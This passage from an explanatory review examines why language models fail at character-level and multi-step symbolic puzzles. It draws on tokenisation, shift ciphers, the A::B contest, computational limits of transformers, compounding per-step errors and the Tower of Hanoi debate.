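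On CUTE, the same treatment lowered Llama's score by 15.3 points from 68.0%, and two other models lost 8.8 and 5.7 points. This seems to be strong evidence against the tokenisation view, but the test has two weaknesses. First, the researchers split up the whole prompt, including the instructions and the questions about words, and models rarely see text like that in training. Llama also lost 16.0 points on school maths problems, where spelling hardly matters. Second, the models still wrote their answers in ordinary tokens, so the experiment removed the difficulty of reading letters but not of writing them.

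Large models handle text split into single letters much better than small ones do. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models the same kind of maths problems one letter at a time. Qwen3-32B's score fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, while Qwen3-0.6B's fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Running CUTE letter by letter on a model as large as Qwen3-32B would therefore be a fairer test than the one on Llama.

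Typing errors also break words into unusual tokens. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mistyped a letter in one word out of ten across four reasoning tests, and the average score of GPT-5.4 with thinking fell from 90.5% to 75.8%. They blame the broken tokens, but the evidence is mixed. A typing error in a number can change the problem itself, and damaged numbers dominated the failures in maths. In a controlled comparison on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.2% with mistyped letters and 68.2% with swapped letters, although both broke up the tokens to the same degree. It scored 66.2% on undamaged text padded to the same length.

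### One word with several encodings

Different token sequences can print as the same text, which might also cause a different kind of error. In January 2026, Ayoobi and colleagues looked for this error in more than 11,000 word replacements by ten open-weight models (their list has eleven). They bracketed 5% of the words in news articles, excluding very common ones, and told each model to replace only the bracketed words.

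The model sometimes replaced the word, sometimes left it unchanged, and sometimes wrote different tokens that printed as the same word. Ayoobi and colleagues call this third result a "phantom edit". Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "February" with and without a space in front, and a model may switch between them. It may also write "unbelievable" as "un", "bel" and "ievable", or "HIV" as "H" and "IV". The paper describes eight such patterns, most of which involve spaces, line breaks or a different split inside the word.

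Ayoobi and colleagues call the share of phantom edits "non-trivial" and chart it for each model but give no overall figure. Larger models were not reliably better at the task. In Gemma 3 4B, 72.2% of phantom edits swapped a single token for another single token, mostly between versions with and without a space. When the researchers blocked the output tokens involved, phantom edits fell to between about 0% and 5%, and most models also left fewer words unchanged.

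The experiment doesn't establish their interpretation that the model treats the new token sequence as a new word and so considers the replacement done. A model that copied the word without attempting any replacement would also produce a phantom edit whenever it used the other encoding. The brackets make this quite likely. A word directly after an opening bracket has no space before it, but the same word in running text does, so a model that copies the word and drops the bracket will often switch tokens for that reason alone. The probe also concerns whole words and lets the model choose the replacement, so it has little bearing on letter puzzles.

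### Larger models and the effect of thinking

The largest models in Wang and colleagues' comparison have 3 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. In November 2026, Zhang, Tong and colleagues converted a much larger model, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B with 27 billion parameters, into a byte-level model (*One Byte, One Token*, 2026). They cut its vocabulary from about 248,000 tokens to the 256 bytes and some control symbols, kept the rest of the network, and trained it further. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for both the original and converted models on five CUTE tasks.

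| Task | Tokens, no thinking | Bytes, no thinking | Tokens, thinking | Bytes, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99 | 99 |
| Insert letters in a word | 21.2 | 44.2 | 85 | 95 |
| Replace letters in a word | 37.2 | 71.2 | 88 | 97 |
| Swap letters in a word | 11.0 | 22.5 | 94 | 100 |
| Insert words in a sentence | 98.0 | 98.2 | 99 | 100 |

Size alone doesn't close the gap in accuracy between letters and words. When it answers without thinking first, the 27-billion-parameter token model inserts words correctly 98.0% of the time and letters 21.2% of the time, much like Wang and colleagues' small models.

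The table also rules out the simplest version of the tokenisation view, in which models fail because they don't know the letters. The original Qwen model spells every test word correctly but gets nearly four out of five insertions wrong. Giving it the letters directly helps a lot, but the converted model still fails more than half of the insertions when it answers immediately.

A byte model with only 200 million parameters scored 99.7% on the same task, probably in large part because of practice. Wang and colleagues trained their models on CUTE-style questions. Their small token models, which had this practice but no visible letters, scored 17.3% to 31.5%. Zhang and colleagues' converted Qwen had visible letters but no training aimed at the test, and it scored 44.2%. Only the models with both came close to 100%. The two projects differ in other ways, though, and in particular Wang and colleagues'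 byte models read bytes from the start of their training, while Qwen switched late.

Thinking makes a bigger difference than bytes do. It raises the original Qwen from 21.2% to 85% on inserting letters and from 11% to 94% on swapping them. A model that thinks can write the word out letter by letter, making each letter a separate token that later passes can read. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) had already used this approach by having the model split a word into letters, edit them and put the word back together, which significantly improved deletion, insertion and replacement without further training.

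Reasoning models mostly succeed at these puzzles despite using the same tokenisers. Critics can cite this against the tokenisation view, but it fits the view well, because models can get round the tokeniser by spelling the word out. The difficulty should return when a model has no room to do this. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Humanity's First Exam drops sharply at its low thinking setting, which is consistent with that prediction, although the score also covers arithmetic and sorting.

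The success of thinking does limit how much tokenisation can explain. Once a model has correctly written out the letters, any later mistake must have another cause, as when ChatGPT's voice mode miscounted the E's in "seventeen". Hidden spelling also cannot explain copying errors in strings where every symbol is a single token.

Developers could avoid the problem by building byte-level models, but these are slower to run. Zhang and colleagues' converted model takes about as long per step as the original, but each step produces one byte instead of a whole token, so it writes English at about a fifth of the speed on the same hardware. It also lost some knowledge that the old tokens had carried. When it answered without thinking first, its accuracy at picking which of four Chinese characters sounds the same as a given one fell from 96.5% to 57.5%.

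## The view that models write probable text instead of applying the rule

Under a shift cipher that moves letters 13 places along the alphabet, the word "stay" becomes "fgnl", and under a shift of 12 it becomes "efmk". Both codes take the same work to decode, but in 2023 GPT-4 decoded about half of a set of ordinary sentences in the first code and fewer than 3% in the second. Both codes turned the same sentences into gibberish, so the way tokens hide spelling is unlikely to explain the gap. A more obvious difference is how often the codes appear online. The first is ROT13, which people use on internet forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and it appears over 100 times as often as a shift of 12.

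McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, traced such differences to training. A system trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text, they argued, should do better when the task, the answer or the input is common, even in puzzles where probability has no bearing on what is right. ("Autoregression" is the technical name for predicting each word from the words before it.)

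They claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming models cannot do the harder ones. The evidence supports this comparative claim much better than the stronger claim that the model never applies the rule and only writes what usually comes next.

### How probability can affect a puzzle with one answer

The argument rests on Bayes' rule. A model decoding a message has to find the most probable output for the given input, which is the output with the highest value of

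P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the coded text fits a candidate answer, and the second measures how common that answer is in general. In a shift cipher, the first factor should be 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, so the second should have no influence. But trained networks are rarely that exact. If a network gives a wrong answer even a small positive score for fit, the result depends partly on how common that answer is.

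One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In ROT13 its last word is "bjy", while "own" would be "bja", but GPT-4 answered "own". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model scores how well "owl" fits the code at 0.9 and how well "own" fits at 0.01, and that "own" is a thousand times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". Multiplying fit by relative likelihood gives 10 for "own" and 0.9 for "owl", so the model would write "own". If it decoded more precisely and scored the fit of "own" at only 0.0001, "own" would get 0.1 and the model would write "owl".

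The example also shows that a model could stop making this mistake by applying the rule more exactly, without changing which words it treats as likely. McCoy and colleagues use the formula to describe the problem that a model has to solve, and they do not claim that networks compute the two factors separately.

The formula leads to three predictions. Models should do better on common answers, because P(output) is higher. They should do worse on rare tasks, because training included few such examples, which makes their estimates of the fit poor. The rarity of the input should matter less, since a model that has learned a task can often handle inputs that were not in its training data.

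### The experiments on GPT-4 and other models of 2023 and 2024

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, mostly without asking for a chain of thought. The cipher prompts gave the shift and one worked example. To estimate how common each shift is, they examined uses of shift ciphers in C4, a large collection of web text. The three most common shifts were 13, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 1 (a natural choice for textbook examples).

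GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences at a shift of 1 and 76% at a shift of 3, but only 2% at a shift of 2. The amount of counting can't explain this, since a shift of 2 takes less counting than a shift of 3. How common each shift is in C4 explains the results well, though not perfectly, because GPT-4 did better at 1 and 3 than at 13, by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents.

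To vary the probability of the answer, they took 100 news sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They swapped some words for unlikely ones with the same number of letters and tokens, then shuffled the words to make sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on this and other comparisons.

| Task | Common case | Rare case | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
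|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode ROT13 | Answer is an ordinary sentence | Answer is shuffled words | 51% | 13% |
| Encode in ROT13 | Input is an ordinary sentence | Input is shuffled words | 21% | 11% |
| Reverse the order of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence | Answer is shuffled words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Answer is an ordinary sentence | Answer is shuffled words | 83% | 2% |
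| Write in Pig Latin | Usual ending "-ay" | Invented ending "-uv" | 39% | 13% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | From second letters | 76% | 3% |

Reversing and swapping involve whole words, so a model can do both without knowing any spelling. The tokenisation view therefore cannot explain the large gaps on these tasks. GPT-4 also spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly in a separate test. The acronym result is weaker evidence, because Hiraoka and Inui's work on embeddings suggests that models can recover a token's first letter more easily than its second.

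Encoding and decoding are the same operation in ROT13, because 13 is half of 26. Yet in the two ROT13 rows, GPT-4 scored 51% when it decoded text into an ordinary sentence and 21% when it encoded an ordinary sentence. This fits the prediction that the answer's probability matters more than the input's.

GPT-4's wrong answers show how far it was applying the rule. At a shift of 13, they differed from the right answer by an average of 3.4 single-character edits per sentence. At a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and many answers were well-known sayings. GPT-4 decoded a message about a doctor of humanities who had founded a newspaper as "To be or not to be, that is the question". For that message, it wrote probable text instead of applying the rule. At a shift of 13, it applied the rule, or something close to it, but occasionally wrote a more probable word.

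The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added tests of Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests it used a more general method, but its accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13. Gemini 1.0 scored close to zero at every shift, so its cipher results are not evidence for or against the view.

### Separating memory, probability and slips

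GPT-4 had to answer most of these questions without writing out any steps first. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had it write out each decoded letter before the answer, so they could see where probability affected its output. They tested all 25 shifts on seven-letter strings that ranged from words like "mariner" to nonsense like "xcbrouw". Every string was two tokens long, so differences in token count couldn't affect the comparison.

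The researchers worked out in advance what results different methods would produce. A model that applied the rule exactly would score perfectly at every shift. A model that relied on memorised examples would benefit most at a shift of 13, and one that relied on probability would favour real words. If a model applied the rule but made occasional mistakes, its accuracy would fall as the shift grew towards 13 and then recover, because the quickest way to undo a shift of 25 is to move one place forward.

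GPT-4's results combined the last three patterns, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends. Accuracy fell from a shift of 1 to a shift of 12 and recovered at the highest shifts. It also jumped at 13, although 13 requires more steps than any other shift if the solver can move in either direction. In a statistical model of GPT-4's answers, the probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift and the number of steps each had a clear, separate effect.

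Some of the errors only make sense if GPT-4 was following a procedure. With shifts from 20 to 23, it often moved a letter the right distance in the wrong direction. For example, a solver can undo a shift of 22 by moving each letter forward four places, but GPT-4 sometimes moved letters back four. This is a mistake in carrying out the procedure, and it doesn't suggest that GPT-4 was favouring familiar text.

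The table compares the letters GPT-4 wrote out with its final answer. It gives counts out of 100 strings for the most and least probable groups.

| | Shift 13, common words | Shift 13, nonsense | Shift 4, common words | Shift 4, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All written letters right | 16 | 16 | 26 | 21 |
| Final answer right | 70 | 26 | 53 | 8 |
| Wrong letters, then right answer | 55 | 19 | 34 | 1 |
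| Right letters, then wrong answer | 1 | 9 | 7 | 14 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly in 16 cases out of 100, both for common words and for nonsense. The whole gap in its final answers, 70 correct for common words and 26 for nonsense, arose when it put the letters together. For instance, it might turn S, T, A, Z into "STAY". Such changes corrected 55 of the common words and made only one wrong, but they introduced errors into more than half of the nonsense strings that GPT-4 had decoded correctly.

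The models therefore applied the rule equally poorly in both cases, and a preference for familiar words then changed the result, usually for the better when the answer was a real word. Because both processes affected the output, it is inaccurate to say that the models wrote probable text instead of applying the rule.

The preference for real words does not explain everything in the table. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 also recovered 19 nonsense strings from faulty letters, compared with one at a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13 it could also go straight from the code to the answer, because it had seen so much ROT13 in training. If so, memory helped with strings that GPT-4 had almost certainly never seen, perhaps by supplying familiar letter pairs.

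Two further experiments support the idea that GPT-4 was partly applying the rule. When Prabhakar and colleagues had it write an asterisk in place of each letter, its accuracy fell to about the level it reached when answering immediately, so it had been using the letters it wrote. When they posed the same puzzle with sequences of numbers, GPT-4 was nearly perfect, compared with an average of 32% for letters, so it could carry out the procedure, but much less reliably on the alphabet.

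### Reasoning models from o1 onwards

The bias persisted in o1, which OpenAI trained to solve problems by reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested the September 2024 preview of o1 on some of the same tasks. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was more accurate on probable answers in all four tasks where they varied the answer's probability, and it also tended to write fewer reasoning tokens for them.

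Task rarity mostly stopped affecting o1's accuracy. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 3%. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answers were ordinary sentences, and did better on 13 only when the answers were less probable. The advantage for alphabetical over reverse alphabetical order also returned when the sorting task used only words that begin with "i", which made it harder. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks.

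Extra tokens are ambiguous evidence because users could not see o1's chain of thought. A sentence like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" looks like a decoding error, so a careful solver would go back and check it. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) reports this behavior in two models whose reasoning is visible. When the right answer was nonsense, QwQ-32B kept questioning it and often ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 also noted that its result made no sense in English, but still gave the right answer. Checking whether the result is readable helps when decoding real messages, but not when a test's answer is deliberately unreadable.

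No one appears to have repeated the full set of experiments on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, for which only partial results exist. The 47% and 92% figures come from a preview model more than two years old, so they are a poor guide to how GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 would score.

Musawi and Lu's main results concern GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. They asked it to decode 25 English texts and 25 nonsense ones at several shifts, and it usually listed the letter mappings first. It got 100% of the English texts right at a shift of 3, 80% at 6 and 68% at 9. For the nonsense texts, the figures were 28%, 40% and 32%, so the well-known shift of 3 no longer had an advantage. Musawi and Lu conclude that GPT-4o had memorised how particular English words look under a shift of 3. This is plausible, but the nonsense results suggest that it also had a general procedure, which worked about a third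 of the time at each shift. When they asked for a program, GPT-4o wrote correct code every time, though Musawi and Lu suspect that it had memorised this too.

They could give DeepSeek-R1 only one puzzle, because its servers were unstable. It decoded the text correctly, but when they asked it to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, it failed to produce the right answer, "udnler coptzh", in all five attempts. Two attempts ended in "thz", which replaces the rare pair "tz" with the very common "th", as we would expect if models write probable text. The other three contained errors that probability doesn't explain, such as "udnelr" for "udnler". Five attempts at one puzzle are weak evidence, and R1 is long out of date.

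*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested adding a generated strategy to the prompt. This helped most on uncommon shifts, and it improved two early reasoning models, o3-mini at its low setting and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The suggested reason is that the strategy explains what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If that is correct, some of the errors on uncommon shifts came from a missing step that a short instruction could supply. But GPT-4o did worse with the added strategy, often because it misplaced the letters s and t.

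Counting provides more recent evidence, though only of a related bias. In 2023, GPT-4 counted more accurately when the right answer was a common number such as 100 than when it was a rarer one such as 83. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models, including recent frontier ones, to count identical items in a row. Claude Fable 5 was almost always exact up to 317 items and then failed abruptly. When models were given more items than they could count reliably, their larger errors were often round-number answers.

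This is what we would expect from the Bayesian argument. How common a number is makes a difference only once the model loses the exact count, and it then falls back on familiar numbers. Dai and Fan do not draw this connection, and one of their results suggests a different cause. A preference for familiar numbers wouldn't produce the pattern they found in Gemini 3.7 Flash, where many errors were exactly 100 too low and persisted when the model had to write the number in words.

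Current models also sometimes answer the famous version of a puzzle and miss the changed detail, as some did in Humanity's First Exam. This is probably the same bias, but it accounts for a small part of their errors. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues wrote that running code seemed necessary for good performance on their tasks. That no longer looks right, since the strongest models solve nearly all of the exam's short symbol puzzles without tools.

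### How much the bias can explain

Probability also influences how people read. McCoy and colleagues cite psychological studies in which readers process probable sentences more easily, and a 2013 experiment by Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi in which participants often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the mother gave the candle to the daughter. The participants knew the grammatical rule for reading the sentence but overrode it because the literal meaning was so unlikely.

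The comparison is limited because these studies are about reading, and McCoy and colleagues did not give their ciphers to people. They expect that people would also turn "owl" into "own", but that their accuracy would differ much less between shifts, since someone who can count back 13 letters can also count back 12. A competent person would be unlikely to score only 2% at a shift of 2, as GPT-4 did. That score is good evidence that GPT-4 had no general method for shift ciphers when it answered at once.

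The view works best for puzzles where the right answer is close to a more familiar one, as "owl" is to "own". In A::B, the puzzle with facing # signs, hardly any final string is more familiar than another. The view can still explain why the task is hard, since it is rare, but it doesn't predict which wrong answer a model will give, so failures there give it little support. It also doesn't directly explain copying mistakes in which a model continues from the wrong one of several similar passages nearby.

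### What would refute the view

A fair test needs a model that makes some mistakes but not too many. Researchers would ask it to decode words and nonsense strings matched for length, number of tokens and shift. If it did equally well on both, and its wrong answers were no more common in ordinary text than the right ones, the comparative claim would be false for that model. A shuffled alphabet would make the test cleaner, because the model could not have memorised examples of the code.

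A perfect score on both sets would not refute the claim, since the predicted difference can appear only if the model makes errors. The strongest models now make almost no mistakes on short symbol puzzles, so the test would need longer strings or a lower thinking setting.

This makes the view harder to refute than it should be. When o1 scored about the same on common and rare tasks, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder until a difference appeared, and pointed to the token counts. That is a reasonable way to look for a small effect. But if each new generation of models needs harder puzzles before the effect shows up, the effect explains fewer of the mistakes people run into.

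The stronger claim is that models write probable text and apply no rule. If so, accuracy on nonsense strings should be close to zero, and the number of steps in the rule should not matter. Prabhakar and colleagues' results contradict this for GPT-4 with written steps, which decoded 26 of 100 nonsense strings at a shift of 13 and did worse as the number of steps increased. The claim fits GPT-4 much better at a shift of 10 without written steps, where the model could decode a message about a newspaper founder as text from Shakespeare.

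## The view that models have no dependable procedure for many steps

A model has hardly any familiar answer to fall back on in the A::B puzzle, with its facing # signs, yet the best models of early 2024 usually got it wrong. Another explanation is that a model can apply a rule once but has no dependable way to apply it dozens of times when each step starts from the result of the last.

VictorTaelin, who devised A::B, put forward an extreme version of this view in an April 2024 post that called A::B "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve". The post survives as a quotation on the prediction-market page *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*. By "GPTs", VictorTaelin meant all models built on the transformer, the 2017 network design behind most language models. VictorTaelin argued on the contest page that these models can't carry out long symbolic manipulations, however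 large they become. VictorTaelin concluded that they would never learn new concepts or prove hard theorems, since both take long reasoning, which depends on such manipulations.

Language models have since proved open conjectures, so the prediction about theorems was wrong, at least for systems allowed to use tools. The claim about symbolic manipulation needs a separate test, and VictorTaelin set one up.

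### The $10,000 contest

The original prompt ended with a string of seven symbols, and VictorTaelin soon conceded that models could solve strings that short. With four choices for each symbol, only 16,384 such strings exist. The contest therefore used random strings of twelve symbols, of which there are nearly 17 million, and the prize was $10,000 for the first prompt that solved at least 45 out of 50.

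Entrants could choose any public transformer model and write a prompt of up to 8,000 tokens containing anything, including worked examples. They could not train the model on the puzzle or let it run code. The model had to solve each string in a single response of up to 32,000 tokens, which left plenty of room to write out the steps. Although a string of twelve can need 36 steps, the contest's strings needed at most 24.

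The first entries solved only about 10% of the strings. Within 48 hours the success rate had passed 90%, according to the newsletter summary *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, and a user called futuristfrog had won the prize.

VictorTaelin then offered $2,500 for the cheapest prompt that solved at least ten of twelve puzzles. The winner, choltha, used Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, with a prompt written mostly by another user, aniemerg. Running the twelve puzzles cost $2.76, and the model wrote about 1,270 tokens per puzzle on average. A rival entry solved eleven of twelve with a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so success didn't depend on one company's model.

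The prompt that won this second prize gives the model a very detailed procedure. It lists all sixteen pairs of neighbours, including the twelve that don't change, which guards against errors like Mixtral's rewriting of A# A#. It numbers the symbols, which makes a missing one easier to notice. It also works through ten examples. In each, the solver goes through the string from left to right, notes what happens to each pair, and builds the next line from those notes. The contest didn't test these features one at a time, so its results don't show which mattered most.

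Working in passes also saves a lot of copying. A single pass rewrites every facing pair in the string, which is safe because no symbol can belong to two facing pairs. One of the prompt's examples needs 17 rewrites, but the solver finishes them in six passes. The worst string of twelve symbols takes 11 passes. The worst string of twenty takes 19, so the solver copies 380 symbols instead of 2,000, not counting the notes on each pair. The solver still has to get 100 swaps right, but has far fewer chances to lose a symbol between one line and the next.

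A good prompt wasn't enough with every model. In a quick early test, aniemerg's prompt solved ten out of ten strings with Claude 3 Opus and five out of ten with GPT-4 Turbo. Choltha also tried to make the cheaper Claude 3 Sonnet work, but it made too many mistakes to reach ten out of twelve. When a commenter ran an entry by the user IronChariot, it solved eight of the twelve strings, and three of the four failures came from hitting a 4,096-token limit before finishing rather than from misapplying the rules.

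During the contest, Reshetnikov (2024) published Claude 3 Opus's explanation of its own repeated failures on A::B. The explanation listed as possible causes a poor understanding of which pairs to rewrite, a failure to catch mistakes, and an architecture unsuited to the task. This is weak evidence about the cause because language models can't reliably explain how they work. Choltha's entry also showed within days that the same model could solve most of the strings with a better prompt.

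The model did make one sound suggestion, though, which was to check that the string's length stays odd or even. A swap leaves the length unchanged and a vanishing pair removes two symbols, so a change from odd to even means the solver has dropped or added symbols. A stricter check is to subtract the number of #A from the number of A#, and to do the same for B. No rule changes either result, so this also catches an A that has turned into a B.

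The contest refuted the claim that transformers can't carry out these manipulations at all. It didn't show that the models of 2024 could work out a good procedure for themselves, because entrants were free to supply one. Before the win, VictorTaelin had predicted that no GPT would ever solve strings of twenty symbols without running code, and had argued that a win at twelve would not prove that GPTs could solve the puzzle in general. Both statements stayed on the page afterward, but they don't show what VictorTaelin concluded from the result.

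The prediction market was on a harder version, in which GPT-5 would have to solve strings of at least twenty symbols consistently, without tools and with only the original short prompt. Traders put the chance of success at 79%, but that is their opinion and not a test result. Results on other puzzles suggest that the strongest current models would do well on A::B. GPT-6.2 Astra made at most one mistake in 192 attempts at the symbol puzzles in Humanity's First Exam, without a special prompt explaining how to proceed. But those puzzles are shorter than the worst strings of twenty symbols.

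### What a model can compute in one pass

VictorTaelin blamed the architecture, and its fixed number of layers does limit what one forward pass can do. Theorists describe this limit with TC0, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length. The circuits may grow wider with the input, but not exponentially, and may contain gates that switch on when at least a certain number of their inputs are on. Under common assumptions about the precision of its arithmetic, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in one forward pass.

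Theorists expect some simple-looking problems to be beyond what a transformer can solve in one pass through its fixed number of layers. Suppose someone has five cups in a row and swaps pairs of them many times. Each swap acts on the result of the earlier ones, and no one knows how to work out the final order of arbitrarily many swaps in a fixed number of layers. A transformer that has to give the final order immediately should therefore fail once the list of swaps is long enough. If it can write down the order after every swap, each pass has to handle only one swap, so the fixed number of layers no longer prevents it from finding the final order.

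In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (2026), Boman reviews this theory and warns against general claims about what transformers can or can't compute. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that writing out steps can increase what a transformer is able to compute, by an amount that depends on the number of steps and on details of the design. Schuurmans and colleagues showed the same year that a model with no limit on how much it writes can, in principle, carry out any computation. So the theory's limits apply to models that answer at once. The theory doesn't support the claim that transformers can never perform long manipulations when they write out their work, as the contest allowed.

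A::B turns out to be easy even by the standard of a single pass. The bracket shortcut already showed that the A's and B's cancel separately, so the solver needs only counting. It keeps a running total for each letter, adding one for a symbol with # on the right and subtracting one for a symbol with # on the left. For the seven-symbol specimen, the totals are:

| Symbol | A# | A# | B# | #A | B# | #B | #A |
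|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A symbol with # on the right survives if its letter's total never later falls below the value it has at that symbol. The first B# survives because it brings B's total to 1 and the total never drops below 1 afterward. The second B# vanishes because it brings the total to 2 and the next symbol takes it back to 1. Both A#'s vanish because A's total ends at 0. A symbol with # on the left survives only if it takes its letter's total to a new low below zero, and none does here, so the answer is B#, as before.

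To put several survivors in order, the solver counts how many come before each one. The method uses only addition and comparison, which counting gates can do for every position in the string at once, so the puzzle lies within TC0. The swap rules in A::B let the two letters pass through each other, which makes the puzzle easier than matching two kinds of nested brackets, where a round bracket can't close across a square one.

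The depth limit alone therefore doesn't rule out solving A::B, even when a model has to answer immediately. Some fixed number of layers is enough, but a particular model may have fewer or may not have learned the method. Boman likewise argues that we can't infer what a trained model has learned from proofs about its architecture, or the architecture's limits from the trained model's failures. Training on ordinary text gives a model little reason to learn the counting method for A::B, but Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers can learn shallow shortcuts for some computations that people would carry out one step at a time.

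The strongest models perform worse at low thinking settings, but this doesn't show how much the depth limit matters in practice, because the view that models can't see the letters predicts the same drop.

Boman proposes a more direct way to test whether a model depends on its written steps. Researchers would compare the model's answers after it writes its own steps with its answers after they insert correct steps, steps with one small error, or irrelevant text of the same length. Boman reports no results yet, but Prabhakar and colleagues ran a similar test with ciphers, in which GPT-4 wrote asterisks instead of letters.

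### How small errors add up

Writing out the steps avoids the depth limit but gives the model many chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the answer, the probability of a correct answer after n steps is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 6 steps | 36 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 70% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 96% | 90% | 37% |
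| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 90% |

The columns for 36 and 100 steps correspond to the worst A::B strings of twelve and twenty symbols. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail most of the worst strings of twenty. If its error rate fell to a tenth, it would solve nine out of ten. A moderate improvement in the same kind of network could therefore look like a sudden new ability, and a low score on long strings doesn't show that a model lacks the procedure.

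The formula also shows that the contest was lenient. A 90% success rate on a string of average difficulty, which takes six steps, requires only 98.3% accuracy per step. For the hardest strings in the contest, which take 24 steps, the same success rate requires 99.6%.

Real models don't fit the formula exactly, partly because they can correct themselves. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Reasoning models do this kind of checking, so their accuracy on single steps can understate how well they do on whole puzzles.

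The formula also treats the steps as independent. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites an argument by Sinha and colleagues (2025) that models do worse on long tasks because their own earlier mistakes influence them. A model continues the text in its context, so errors in that text make further errors more likely. This makes recovery less likely and lowers the average accuracy of later steps, but it can't lower the chance of a flawless run, because a flawless run contains no earlier mistakes.

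Getting one step right can also make the next more likely to be right. When Pushkin and Abbé asked GPT-5.2 for eight moves of a puzzle at a time, it usually got the later moves right if the first was right. Flawless runs should then be more common than they would be if each move's success were independent of the others. By contrast, older models did worse on questions that combine two facts than their accuracy on the separate parts would predict, and Press and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models had the same problem.

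If a model's errors are independent slips, its accuracy should fall gradually as the task gets longer. Claude Fable 5 instead failed abruptly in Dai and Fan's counting tests, which looks more like a method that stops working beyond a certain size. However, counting a row of items is not the same as writing out a long series of rewrites.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed study by Apple researchers, tested models on long puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. The models' performance fell sharply as the puzzles got bigger, and putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. The second finding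 matters more for this view because it suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it.

A model's success rate can appear to collapse as disks are added even if the model is equally reliable on every move, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model gets 99.9% of moves right, the formula gives an 88% chance of solving the puzzle with seven disks (127 moves), 36% with ten (1,023 moves) and less than 2% with twelve (4,095 moves).

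Critics also raised two objections to the study's scoring. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), points out that full solutions to the larger towers can exceed the number of tokens a model may write. The paper lists Anthropic's Claude Opus model (as C. Opus) and Lawsen as its authors. At about ten tokens per move, a tower of fifteen disks needs more than 300,000 tokens, so a model that stops early, or describes the method instead of listing every move, hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The second objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle, in which a small boat has to ferry people across under certain restrictions. Some of the larger versions had no solution, so every model was bound to fail them.

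The objection that some puzzles were impossible to solve is valid for those puzzles, but it doesn't apply to the Tower of Hanoi. Output limits explain failures on the largest towers but not mistakes in the middle of shorter solutions.

According to Pushkin and Abbé, Opus and Lawsen also found that the same models could write a Python function that produces the complete solution. As with a program for A::B, this is good evidence that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out themselves for thousands of moves. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about what counts as solving the puzzle.

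### Splitting a long run into single moves

If long runs fail because errors build up, it should help to give the model one move at a time. An ordinary program can store the current position, ask the model for the next move and the resulting position, and then send that position to a fresh call without the earlier history. Each call produces only a short answer, so output limits are no longer a problem.

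The program can also query the model several times for each move and take a vote. In *Solving a million-step LLM task with zero errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) collected votes until one answer led by a set margin, and filtered out responses that looked suspicious. The task was a Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

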